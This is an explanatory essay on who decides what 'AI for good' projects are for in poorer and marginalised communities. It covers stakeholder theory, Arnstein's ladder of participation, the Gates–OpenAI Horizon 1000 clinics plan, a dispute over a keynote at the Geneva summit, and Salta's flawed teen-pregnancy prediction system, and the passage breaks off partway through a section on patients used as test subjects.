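# Who decides what counts as beneficial AI for marginalised communities

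## What is the difference between a beneficiary and a primary stakeholder?

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and uses them to classify, predict or write, now affects many people who had no part in making it. Governments, charities and companies use it to recognise crop disease in photographs, to support diagnosis where doctors are scarce and to decide which dirt roads to mend first. They often call these projects "AI for good", a label for programmes that present AI as a way to meet social aims such as health, food or education. The people affected are often poor, rural or Indigenous. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the major decisions about what AI is for and what safeguards it has are made mostly in richer countries, while the effects spread worldwide.

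Many people in international development want to change that. *Beyond digital rights* (Zaber and Khene, 2025) argues that affected communities should become co-designers of AI systems instead of end-users. In other words, they should be primary stakeholders and not just beneficiaries. But the term "primary stakeholder" is less clear than it sounds, because aid agencies have for decades applied it to people who may have no say.

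### Words for the people on the receiving end

A beneficiary is a person a project's makers intend to help, whether or not that person has any say in it. In trust law, a beneficiary can sue a careless trustee, but the beneficiary of an aid project usually has no such remedy and can accept the help, ignore it or complain.

"Stakeholder" is a wider term. Its usual definition comes from *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984), a book for managers, which defines a stakeholder as anyone, alone or in a group, who can affect whether a company achieves its purpose or who feels the effects when it does. This includes employees, banks, environmentalists and governments. The book opens with a fictional chief executive whose diary is filling up with unions, regulators and protesters, and a later chapter sets out "offensive", "defensive" and "holding" programmes for dealing with such groups. In the preface,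 Freeman mentions a separate effort, with a colleague, to treat management as a duty of trust owed to stakeholders, which would be a far stronger idea. The usual definition carries no such duty. Under it, managers take stakeholders into account but remain in charge.

A rights-holder has a legal or moral claim that others must respect, not just an interest for them to weigh. A surgeon cannot override a competent patient's refusal by showing that the operation would do good. Indigenous peoples assert this kind of claim when they invoke free, prior and informed consent, which requires outsiders to seek their agreement before a project starts, without pressure and with full information. One farmer can be a beneficiary, a stakeholder and a rights-holder at once, but only the last status implies that the farmer could refuse.

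A marginalised community is a group that a society's main institutions exclude or serve badly, for reasons such as poverty, ethnicity, caste, language or remoteness. The word "community" suggests that all members want the same thing, which is true of few groups of any size. Whether someone is marginalised also depends on whom they are compared with. For example, a landowner in an Indigenous village may have a great deal of influence there but little in the capital.

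"Global South" is shorthand for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whose positions differ widely. Zaber and Khene found that most AI-for-development projects cluster in a few African countries that already have digital industries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Anthony and colleagues cite a ranking of the ten economies with the most AI start-ups, in which China and India are the only Global South countries. They also note that the same harms occur within rich countries. In the United States, commercial algorithms used to guide health care more than halved the number of Black patients selected for care they needed.

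For that reason they prefer "Global Majority" for people who are Black, Asian, Indigenous or of mixed heritage, or whom others have labelled ethnic minorities. They keep "Global South" for states and institutions. The newer term is also flawed because it sorts people largely by race, so it includes a software billionaire in Bengaluru but excludes people in a poor white mining town.

### Two meanings of "primary stakeholder"

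The management scholar Max Clarkson gave "primary stakeholder" its business meaning in 1995, defining it as a group whose continuing participation a company needs to survive. Shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers qualify, as do the governments and communities that provide markets and infrastructure. Farmers who use a free advice service funded by a foundation would probably not qualify. If they stopped using it, the company that runs the service would still have its grant, at least until the foundation looked at the usage figures. On Clarkson's test, the foundation is the primary stakeholder because the company depends on its grant.

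In the same year the Overseas Development Administration, then Britain's aid agency, used the term differently in its staff guidance on stakeholder analysis. It defined primary stakeholders as the people a project ultimately affects, for better or worse, including both beneficiaries and people forced off their land by the project. Secondary stakeholders were the intermediaries who deliver the aid. The agency also told staff to rate each group separately for importance (the priority the agency gave to the group's needs) and influence (the group's power over the project). A primary stakeholder could therefore rate high on importance and have almost no influence.

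In the aid sense of the term, beneficiaries are already primary stakeholders, and have been on paper since at least 1995. A funder that starts calling farmers primary stakeholders instead of beneficiaries therefore gives them nothing new. The demand to treat people as primary stakeholders makes sense only if the term is used in a stronger sense, for someone whose interests come first and who shares in making decisions.

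In ordinary trade, the customer both pays for and receives the goods, and can take their money elsewhere. In aid, donors pay and local people receive. *Is it for donors or locals?*, a study of how aid projects report their results that considers a peacebuilding project in Sri Lanka, found that differences in power let donors take over the role of client from local people. The finding concerns aid in general and a project in one country, but a donor who pays for an AI system is in the same position.

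In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed three attributes to explain which stakeholders managers attend to, and these offer a useful way to describe the resulting gap. Power is the ability to get a company to do what it otherwise would not, by force, money or standing. Legitimacy means that others accept the claim as proper. Urgency means that the claim matters greatly to those who make it and cannot wait. Managers attend quickly to a group with all three. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called a group "dependent" if it had legitimacy and urgency but no power. Their example was the residents of the Alaskan coast after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil there in 1989. The residents had a proper and pressing claim, but they needed the state, the courts or the company's goodwill to get anything done about it.

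Most communities on the receiving end of AI projects are dependent in this sense. A farmer with pests in the maize has a claim that any funder would accept as legitimate, and it is urgent because an answer is useful for only a few weeks. Such a group can rely on the power of a patron, such as a ministry or a sympathetic charity, for as long as the patron stays interested, or it can acquire some power of its own. The model identifies power as what dependent groups lack, but it cannot settle whether they should have more, because it describes whom managers heed and not whom they ought to heed.

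### Six decisions in one project

"Having a say" is too vague to check. Anyone who deploys an AI system has to make at least six decisions, and a community may have power over only some of them.

1. The aim: which problem is the project supposed to solve?
2. The choice of tool: is AI the right means, compared with whatever else the money could buy?
3. The data: whose information goes into the system, and on what terms?
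4. The success measure: which outcome counts, and how much error is tolerable?
5. The launch: when is the system ready, and for whom?
6. The power to change or stop it: who can alter or withdraw the system once it is running?

Several of these technical questions are partly moral. Anthony and colleagues note that developers choose what a model should optimise, which tests it must pass and when it is ready for the field. Developers also decide which kind of mistake is more acceptable. A model that screens for tuberculosis can frighten healthy people or miss sick ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Their choice of training data matters too. When Tanzania's government wanted AI to help set its road-repair budget, the existing algorithms failed because their makers had trained them on smooth American and European roads. The government and its research partners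 had to label a new set of local images by hand. After a system launches, people in the Global South who complain to a multinational often reach a regional sales office, while the staff who could fix the fault work at headquarters, commonly in the United States.

An invented example shows how the six are related. A foundation pays a software company to build a chatbot that gives crop advice by voice message to maize farmers in a dry hill district.

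Suppose first that the farmers are beneficiaries. The foundation sets the aim of higher maize yields and chooses a chatbot because the grant comes from its AI programme. The company trains the chatbot on farming manuals and trials from a research station in the wetter lowlands, and keeps the farmers' questions for use in other products. The measures of success are the number of farmers who send a message each month and the average yield on a sample of plots. The company launches the chatbot at planting time, once its answers match those of the company's own crop scientists nine times in ten. If the chatbot recommends a fertiliser that no shop in the district stocks, a farmer can mark the answer as unhelpful. The service closes when the grant runs out.

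The farmers may still gain a good deal. Anthony and colleagues relay a report that image-recognition tools for spotting pests saved smallholders in Tanzania $100 million, and a farmer doesn't need a seat on any board to benefit from a saved crop.

Now suppose the same money goes through an association that the farmers elect, and the association makes the decisions. Its members care less about the average harvest than about never losing a whole one, so they make getting through a dry year the aim. They compare the chatbot with a weekly radio programme and paid advisers who visit farms, and they choose a smaller chatbot and one adviser because some households have no phone. They contribute records from their own fields and license them for this service only. They count how many families had to sell animals or borrow after a bad season. They would rather get "I don't know" from the chatbot than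 a guess, since a wrong guess can lose them a year's food. They try the service in ten villages for one season and then vote on the rest. The association can demand a correction, suspend the service or end the contract.

The association might choose badly, and its better-off members might make most of the decisions. It might also choose the same chatbot as the foundation and judge it by the same yields. The two projects would then look alike at launch, but when something later went wrong, only the farmers in the association's project could do something about it.

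### Arnstein's ladder

City planners have a well-known scale for these differences. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the kinds of participation offered in American social programmes into eight rungs, by how much power each gave residents over the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme to revive run-down neighbourhoods, and drew many of the examples from it.

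Arnstein classed the two bottom rungs, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation. In manipulation, the lowest rung, officials put residents on advisory committees to secure their endorsement. In one illustration, neighbours sign for a new service centre costing $2 million a year and discover after it opens that it only refers people to the same queues at the same agencies across town. Therapy treats powerless people as patients. A father in Pennsylvania, whose baby had died after a hospital doctor sent the child home, complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency. The board invited him to child-care classes and did not investigate the hospital.

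Informing is the third rung, where information goes only from officials to residents. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Black representatives asked why a half-Black, half-white neighbourhood would get four small playgrounds in its white district and two in its Black one. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs that most residents could not follow, and the meeting approved the plan.

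Consultation, the fourth rung, covers surveys, public meetings and hearings, where people give opinions that nobody has to act on. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all. Most of the mothers had answered without knowing the options, and had asked for something small in the hope of getting it. Arnstein suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed shopping lessons because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the residents could not have forced the change if the planners had refused.

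On the fifth rung, placation, a few residents get seats on a board where others hold the majority, or a committee can advise indefinitely while officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein placed the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on this rung or lower, and called rungs three to five tokenism.

Residents first gain decision-making power at the sixth rung, partnership, where neither side can change the rules alone. In Philadelphia the residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to hire its own staff, and the right to hold back any plan from the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced it. At the seventh rung, delegated power, residents have the dominant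 voice. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven, Connecticut, received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of twenty-one board seats.

The top rung is citizen control, where residents run the programme and outsiders must negotiate to change it. One of Arnstein's examples was an Alabama marketing cooperative that had 1,150 farmers in its first year and an elected board of two poor Black farmers from each of ten counties. No Model City qualified, because federal law gave the city council final authority.

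Arnstein said the ladder is a simplification. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and a real programme might need 150 rungs. A higher rung also does not guarantee a better result. Arnstein listed objections to community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and the chance it gives opportunists within the group, and thought they deserved a serious answer.

One project can also stand on several rungs at once. Suppose the foundation in the invented case surveys farmers about the topics its chatbot should cover, and gives two of them seats on a nine-member board that reviews the success measure. The survey is consultation, and it resembles the playground surveys because nobody has told the farmers that the same money could pay for a visiting adviser. The two seats are placation. The farmers are on the informing rung for decisions about the data and about closing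 the service, but only if someone tells them about those decisions. A veto over the launch would raise them to partnership on that decision without changing their position on the other five.

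## Who decides today what an AI-for-good project is for?

In practice, funders, AI companies, research teams, governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) make the six decisions. The farmers or patients concerned usually become involved after these organisations have settled the main points.

Funders make the first decisions about what a project is for. A foundation that announces money for AI has already decided that AI is the right tool, and often which problems it should address. A health minister who would rather spend the money on nurses' wages has to find it in another budget. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health, pledged $1 billion in September 2026 for two years of AI work. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, lists the pledge's purposes as training models on local languages,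 improving health, upgrading teaching tools and informing small farmers. The foundation also decided how to divide the money, with 40 percent going to health, according to Faizal (2026), in *Gates Foundation allocates $1b for equitable AI*.

Bill Gates had written a month earlier that "all of our work" would "take full advantage of AI", Pollard reports. In November the foundation's Africa head, Dr. Basinga, cautioned against making AI the automatic response to every problem, according to Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but in both the foundation's leaders judge when AI is the right answer.

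Companies often give in kind. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, committed $100 million in credits for its own cloud and AI services to health projects, according to *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026). A Kenyan health provider can choose what to build with such credits, but it can't spend them on a motorbike for a midwife or on a rival's software.

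NGOs may develop a tool and then seek a government's approval. PATH, a global health non-profit based in Seattle, planned a trial in Rwanda to test how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer health questions in languages such as Kinyarwanda. In PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, said the trial would show government partners "that the tool we're proposing to deploy will deliver value". The government can block the launch, but the proposal comes from PATH.

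### Fourteen projects as the partners saw them

In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) asked organisations that had worked with technical partners on AI-for-good projects how the work had gone. Between August and October 2023 they interviewed 16 people for about an hour each. The interviews covered 14 projects in fields that included farming, public health, refugees and Indigenous languages. The interviewees worked for non-profits, international bodies and government agencies. Their technical partners were mostly universities, companies and short programmes that lend out data scientists.

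Funders largely determined which problems these partnerships took up, which solutions they explored and how long the work lasted. One interviewee's organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company for a grant, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's top priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student research team, so the idea also had to be something students could build in that time. The students built a language model to analyse policy documents and published a paper about it. Then the money ran out, and the organisation never used the model.

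Another interviewee, who worked on a platform for sharing humanitarian data, described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor". Someone at a foundation loves the idea of a platform, the team fills it with the features that person wants, and nobody in the field wants it in that form.

University partners judged a project by the accuracy of the model and by whether it led to a publication. But a non-profit in New Zealand that worked on Indigenous languages wanted to know how many people in the community were using the model. The partnership produced publications, but the community did not take up the model. Company partners had products to sell. A data manager at a refugee organisation wanted to adapt a company's software to the organisation's needs, while the company wanted to sell its existing software.

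The organisations whose goals were set aside had put in a lot of work. One went through government ethics approval to collect images for estimating child malnutrition. Another took about a thousand grass measurements on the ground to train a model that analyses satellite-style imagery. Staff on a maternal health project had to gain the trust of mothers who feared that a request for their phone number was a scam. A government project manager in Chile warned a visiting team that its model's accuracy of over 90 percent looked suspicious, because a model that fits its training examples too closely can score well and then fail on new cases.

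Only two of the 14 projects reached real use. Grants ended too early, research labs stopped once they had a paper, and legal obstacles kept some organisations from buying the software they had helped to develop. One of the two successes was a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and saves staff time. The other was a platform that helps government agencies spot misinformation during elections using a simple linear regression, a statistical method far older than modern AI.

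In both projects, the organisation started with a definite need and helped choose the solution. The chatbot's owners also insisted on training, so they could run it after the university left. Lin and colleagues conclude that community organisations should lead projects jointly from the start. This may not be enough, since five of the seven interviewees in their study who had initiated their projects still had nothing in use. Some projects were unfinished at the time of the interviews, so more may have come into use since.

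Most interviewees were nonetheless forgiving. Some said they had learned a lot or now understood the problem better. One recalled a "wow effect" on the organisation's leadership when the team presented models that nobody ever deployed. Publicity and a famous university's name helped with the next funding application. The New Zealand non-profit wondered whether to let its university partner lead a bid, because universities usually won the money. A failed project can therefore be worthwhile for an organisation that lives on grants, but a farmer who was waiting for the tool gets none of these benefits.

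No farmers, patients, funders or technologists took part in the study. The "us" in its title refers to the staff of organisations, and an official at an international agency in Geneva may know little more than a funder about what a refugee wants. The sample also leaned towards projects with English-language publicity, which probably favoured successful ones. On the other hand, only 14 of the 50 organisations the researchers contacted replied, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

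### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a much larger project. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they would commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, or about $50,000 a clinic, to reach 1,000 African primary healthcare clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. GeekWire (2026) reports that the AI tools are meant to help health workers register patients, sort them by urgency, refer them and follow up with them, in line with national clinical guidelines.

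The Gates Foundation chose Rwanda for its AI health partnership with OpenAI. Barrie (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa*, quotes Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, saying the government was "very grateful that the Gates Foundation has chosen Rwanda". Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa's First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* attributes the choice to Rwanda's record in digital health, its well-coordinated health system and its readiness to use AI. These are good reasons to expect a smooth pilot, but they would count against a country with a weaker health system and sicker people. Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries, and Zaber and Khene found AI-for-development projects already clustered in all three.

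Gates also defined the problem as a shortage of health workers. According to his figures, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*, Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, the World Health Organization recommends four, and closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace of hiring and training. Yet Cullinan (2026), in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, reports that two years earlier Rwanda had set a goal of quadrupling its health workforce in four years and had almost achieved it. The two accounts may count different kinds of worker. But if Cullinan's account is right, the 180-year estimate doesn't reflect the current pace, and that estimate was a large part of the argument for relying on AI as well as recruitment.

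Rwanda's government has a say in what the tools do. Ingabire came to the launch wanting decision-support tools for the country's 60,000-plus community health workers, above all for malaria, which makes up about 70 percent of the cases they handle. She also wanted better forecasts of demand for medicines, so that clinics don't run out, and models trained on Rwanda's own data. Cullinan adds that the government was talking to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, about a separate health-planning system. A government with a second supplier is in a better position to bargain with the first. According to a wire report on LexisNexis, the partners would work out with African leaders how best to use the technology. But the partners announced the technology and the number of clinics before that discussion was over.

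The public record shows no deciding role for patients. In its announcement, OpenAI promises support for "African leadership and medical experts" and mentions patients as people whose care should improve. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* describes working alongside health workers, teachers and farmers but doesn't name a decision that any of them controls. Neither statement gives patients a vote on the aim or a way to have a tool withdrawn, though Rwandan officials may well consult patients in ways that no press release mentions.

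The headline target of 1,000 clinics measures how many clinics the programme reaches. If a nurse uses the software to diagnose malaria correctly but the clinic ran out of malaria drugs last week, the clinic still counts towards the target while the patient remains ill. Even a tool that changes how clinicians work may not change patients' outcomes. In Kenya, one study found fewer documented errors in clinics with an AI assistant, while a later trial of a separate system found no significant change in treatment failure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

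OpenAI promised to judge success by "what meaningfully improves care for patients" and health workers, which is a better standard, but it named no outcome and no figure. Funders have an understandable reason to prefer counts of people or places reached, since these come in quickly and deaths avoided are hard to attribute to any one programme. The Gates Foundation's $25 million maternal health partnership in Nigeria with the telecoms company MTN aims to cut preventable deaths, but its headline target is also a count, 500,000 women reached by 2030, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*.

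Horizon 1000 was still largely a plan in July 2026. That month *The New Times*, a Kigali newspaper, described it as a pilot that "plans to deploy" tools in 1,000 clinics, but did not say how many it had reached so far (republished by allAfrica as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, 2026). Gates was in Rwanda at the time and discussed AI and health with President Paul Kagame, according to allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI, Agriculture* (2026).

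### A keynote in Geneva

The power to decide what counts as good also includes control over who may dispute it in public. The best-known forum for such discussions is the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organises it with 53 other UN bodies and the Swiss government, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. In July 2025 the ITU gave a keynote to Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and argues that companies use the label "AI for good" as a shield.

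*AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025) is Birhane's account of a dispute with organisers over the slides for her talk. She had sent an abstract more than a month ahead and the slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change the slides or accept an informal on-stage conversation without visuals. She went through the deck with them, removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She refused to remove one last slide, which called for "No AI for War Crimes". The organisers told her to withdraw but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk.

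Goudarzi's interview with Birhane, *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), adds that the disputed slide carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers offered to accept it if Birhane added hundreds of other logos, so that it no longer singled out those companies. She had already cut a slide that accused Meta of downloading data illegally. She suspected the organisers gave way because another speaker had suggested calling *The New York Times*.

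The ITU replied briefly that speakers were free to give their own views on what technology does in society. Coda Story, which published the reply, noted that the agency did not deny demanding the cuts. The details therefore rest mainly on Birhane's account and the original and altered slides, which she put online. In the ITU's favour, it had invited a known critic and in the end let her give her talk with the contested slide. A UN agency may also have diplomatic reasons to keep accusations against states and named companies off its main stage, though the ITU did not offer that defence in its reply.

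Of the 82 speakers Birhane counted on the summit's main stage, 37 came from industry and three from civil society organisations. She also objected that the organisers judge their success by attendance, sponsorship and the number of apps built rather than by whether lives improve. ITU (2025) began its closing press release by reporting more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries, a figure that also covers a second event held alongside the summit.

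### The case for the present arrangement

The people who run these programmes can defend the way they make decisions. They pay for the work, and a foundation that lets others choose the aim may end up funding work it thinks useless, and may then give less. A foundation can also compare results across dozens of countries, which no village association can do. But the projects need more than money. In those that Lin and colleagues studied, the partner organisations supplied data, ethics approvals and local trust, often for very little in return. And if a clinic's software gives bad advice, the patient suffers for it, whoever paid for the software.

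Governments have a different claim to decide, because a health ministry has to divide scarce staff and medicines among all its districts, while the patients of any one clinic would put their own clinic first. Ingabire could ask for a malaria tool because she had national figures on what health workers treat. Where elections are fair, voters can also remove a government that chooses badly, though this does not guarantee that it represents its poorest citizens well. These are reasons to let ministries decide, but in Horizon 1000 a foundation picked the country.

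The need is also urgent. Lichtenberg cites a World Health Organization estimate that poor-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) reports that Western governments have cut aid by billions of dollars, and that Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, concedes that savings from AI cannot make up for the cuts. Gates argues that the gap in health will widen if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

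Urgency matters most when nobody disputes the need and the tool has one clear job. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, gave an example at the launch of Horizon 1000. Chad has well over a million Sudanese refugees, and the mobile clinics that screen them for tuberculosis have no radiologists. Sands said there was "no alternative" to having AI interpret the results. Spending months there on meetings about how to measure success would leave sick people untreated.

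Sands also expected poorer countries to adopt AI faster than rich ones, partly because they regulate it less. Faster adoption spreads bad tools as well as good ones. He warned that people had tools and were looking for problems to use them on, and that many African clinics lack an internet connection or even electricity. Horizon 1000 is less urgent than the camps in Chad. Its partners gave themselves until 2028 and were still working out how best to use the technology, so there was time to ask patients at the first clinics what they would count as better care.

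## What do critics object to in "AI for good", and how do its defenders answer?

The phrase "for social good" came into AI from data science. According to Berendt's *AI for the Common Good* (2018), Data Science for Social Good has run a summer programme for aspiring data scientists since 2013. The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. By 2019 Google, Facebook, IBM and Intel had web pages on "AI for social good" and Microsoft had one on "AI for good", as Moore noted in *AI for Not Bad* (2019).

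"AI for good" has been defined in several ways. The simplest definition, which Moore calls the "domain definition", is a list of fields, so any project on health or education counts. Others use the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a research field whose projects must accord with those goals. In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues instead proposed seven factors for designing such systems. An earlier paper by Floridi's group had tied the good to human dignity and flourishing, and had paired each benefit of AI with a risk. For example, AI should let people do more without taking away their responsibility. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, find most of these definitions broad and aspirational, and object that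 they tend to ignore what a system does to disadvantaged groups.

Under the domain definition, a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy counts as good before anyone has examined how it works. In 2018 the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina where nearly half the people live in poverty, announced one.

### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft presented the Technology Platform for Social Intervention in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018 (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023, *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*). The system was supposed to predict which children would drop out of school and which girls would become pregnant. Three weeks later the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that it could name girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy, five or six years ahead. A Microsoft representative quoted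 by Global Voices said the algorithms would warn the government so that it could work on prevention.

The ministry's partners included UNICEF, a housing charity and CONIN, a child-nutrition foundation whose founder, Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion, contraceptives and sex education in schools. Urtubey opposed legal abortion and went on television the week Argentina's Congress began hearings on it. A national law had required comprehensive sex education since 2007, but Salta did not provide it until 2018. Almost everyone in this dispute wanted fewer teenage pregnancies but disagreed about the causes. The ministry and its partners looked for the causes in the girls and their homes.

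Field staff visited homes in poor districts, asked questions, took photographs and recorded locations. The data covered 12,000 women and girls aged 10 to 19, according to Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy* (2022). Some came from migrant families and some from Indigenous communities. The records included their age, ethnicity and disabilities, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether the girl was or had been pregnant. They contained nothing about contraception, sex education or sexual violence, and nothing about boys or men.

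None of the published accounts describes anyone asking the girls what help they wanted, or whether they wanted a computer to score them. Refusing would also have been hard. Ana Pérez Declercq, who directs an observatory on violence against women, pointed out to Wired that families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

The developers claimed that 98.2 percent of the system's predictions were correct. Researchers at LIAA, the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory, examined a method that a Microsoft Argentina employee had posted online and that journalists had linked to the governor's claims. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* explains why the figure is worthless. Developers normally train a system on one set of records and test it on another, to see how well it works on people who were not in the training data. The data contained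 too few pregnancies for the system to learn from easily, so the developer used a common technique and made extra examples by copying the pregnant girls' records with small changes. But the developer copied the records before dividing them into the two sets, so the test set was full of near-duplicates of records in the training set.

LIAA's researchers described a hypothetical system given only each girl's first and last name. It could learn nothing useful about pregnancy, but it could get a very high score by memorising names that appeared again in the test. Nobody knows how accurate the real system was.

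LIAA found two other faults. Many families hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, so the data probably included more pregnancies from some social groups than from others. Staff had also recorded each girl's circumstances at the same time as her pregnancy, but predicting a pregnancy five years ahead would require data from five years before it. At best, the system could identify whether a girl was or had been pregnant, which was already a question in the survey.

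Even a perfect forecast would have needed a plan for acting on it, and Wired reports that officials never made clear what would happen to a girl the system flagged.

Feminist groups, who had already mobilised for the abortion debate, joined journalists in publicising the faults, but the campaigners had no power to shut the system down. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of these things. Four other Argentine provinces and one in Colombia negotiated to adopt the system, according to the Eticas Foundation. Four years after the launch, Wired still could not say whether Salta had ended the programme.

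### An undefined "good"

Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, objected in a 2019 talk, *"Good" isn't good enough*, that computer scientists rely on vague notions of what is good or bad in society. People disagree about what would improve a society, so anyone who chooses a project takes a side. Calling the project "good" without defining the word lets them avoid defending that choice.

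Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) points out that projects under the same label have had very different politics, and some help the police. According to Moore, Green criticised crime-prediction work at the University of Southern California's AI for Social Good initiative, thinking the work would bolster racist policing. A police chief and a teenager whom officers stop every week may both want less crime, but they are unlikely to agree that this software is good.

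Green asks people to be open about their political commitments and argue for them, not to adopt one definition. Defenders have a practical answer to the problem of definition. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) describe two years of projects at Microsoft's AI for Good research lab. They write that their expertise is technical, so they rely on partner organisations, which know the field, to help define good outcomes. They also question partners closely about who will use a model's output and for what decision. They have an interest in defending the field, but their approach is more modest than a lab deciding alone what the world needs.

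The approach works only as well as the partner represents the people affected. Salta's system, which came from a different part of Microsoft, also had a partner with local knowledge, the ministry. Letting partners define the outcome would have left the ministry in charge and the girls with no say.

### Technical answers to political problems

Birhane (2026), in *AI for Good*, argues that the problems these projects take on, such as hunger, violence against women and lack of schooling, are political, and that solving them takes political will, negotiation and changes to existing institutions, none of which AI can supply. AI systems also learn from data that reflect existing inequalities. Birhane compares using them for good to "building a palace with rotting wood".

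Birhane gave an example in the 2025 Geneva keynote, which Digital Watch transcribed in *AI for social good* (2025). Amsterdam's city government built an algorithm called Smart Check to assess welfare claimants. The designers left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, used only 15 criteria and invited outsiders to criticise the work. In Birhane's words they "did everything right", but the city still had to halt the system. The case shows that a city can follow the usual advice on fairness and still not get a system it can use, although one failure cannot show that careful design never works.

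Technical projects can also draw attention and money away from simpler remedies. *Experiments with Social Good* (2021), Radhakrishnan's study of health AI in India, quotes the public health activist Vijay Seethappa, who asked why doctors were not working in remote clinics. Software that stands in for those doctors doesn't address why they are absent. Radhakrishnan also criticises a smartphone app that uses AI to estimate newborn babies' weight, arguing that a cheap, accurate scale would do. That is plausible, but Radhakrishnan gives no figures for the cost or accuracy of the app or the scale.

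Defenders can accept much of this and still defend small tools. Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledge the worry about root causes, and advise data scientists to tell partners early when AI cannot meet their goals. One of their projects counts cattle and other herd animals in satellite images so that a partner can monitor whether conservation policies work. The model speeds up a slow job, but people still have to argue about the policy. Birhane's objection is strongest where a government offers the tool in place of a policy. Salta's government, for example, promoted a prediction system after more than ten years without the sex education that the law required.

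### Good publicity and access to data

Companies can benefit from calling a project "AI for good" even when it fails. Birhane sees the label as a shield for companies, and accuses Microsoft and Google of promoting such projects while their technology supports war. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet discuss "ethics washing", activity that looks ethical but has commercial or political motives.

Some critics suspect that companies also want data. In *Imaginations of Good*, Shakir Mohamed (2020) calls this the exploitation critique, the charge that a project claims to serve a community but really aims to collect data and make a profit. Mohamed works at Google's DeepMind laboratory but thinks strong evidence supports the charge. In Salta, Microsoft supplied the basic technology, and a server outside Argentina held the girls' data. The ministry said this was legal. The published accounts don't show that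 Microsoft used the data for its own products, but the girls had no way to check.

A defender can reply that a company's motives and its conduct elsewhere don't determine whether a tool works. If software reads a chest X-ray correctly, the patient benefits. But this doesn't fully answer the critics, who are also concerned about people outside the project. If good publicity in one country helps a company avoid scrutiny in another, the people harmed there don't benefit from the X-ray software. The problem with data is easier to fix, since a contract can specify who may use the records and for what.

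### Poor people as test subjects

Radhakrishnan's main objection is that companies develop their products on patients who have little choice. In 2018 Radhakrishnan interviewed 28 people in southern India, mostly data scientists and medical staff but also four patients, and visited sites testing AI diagnosis. One system was meant to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

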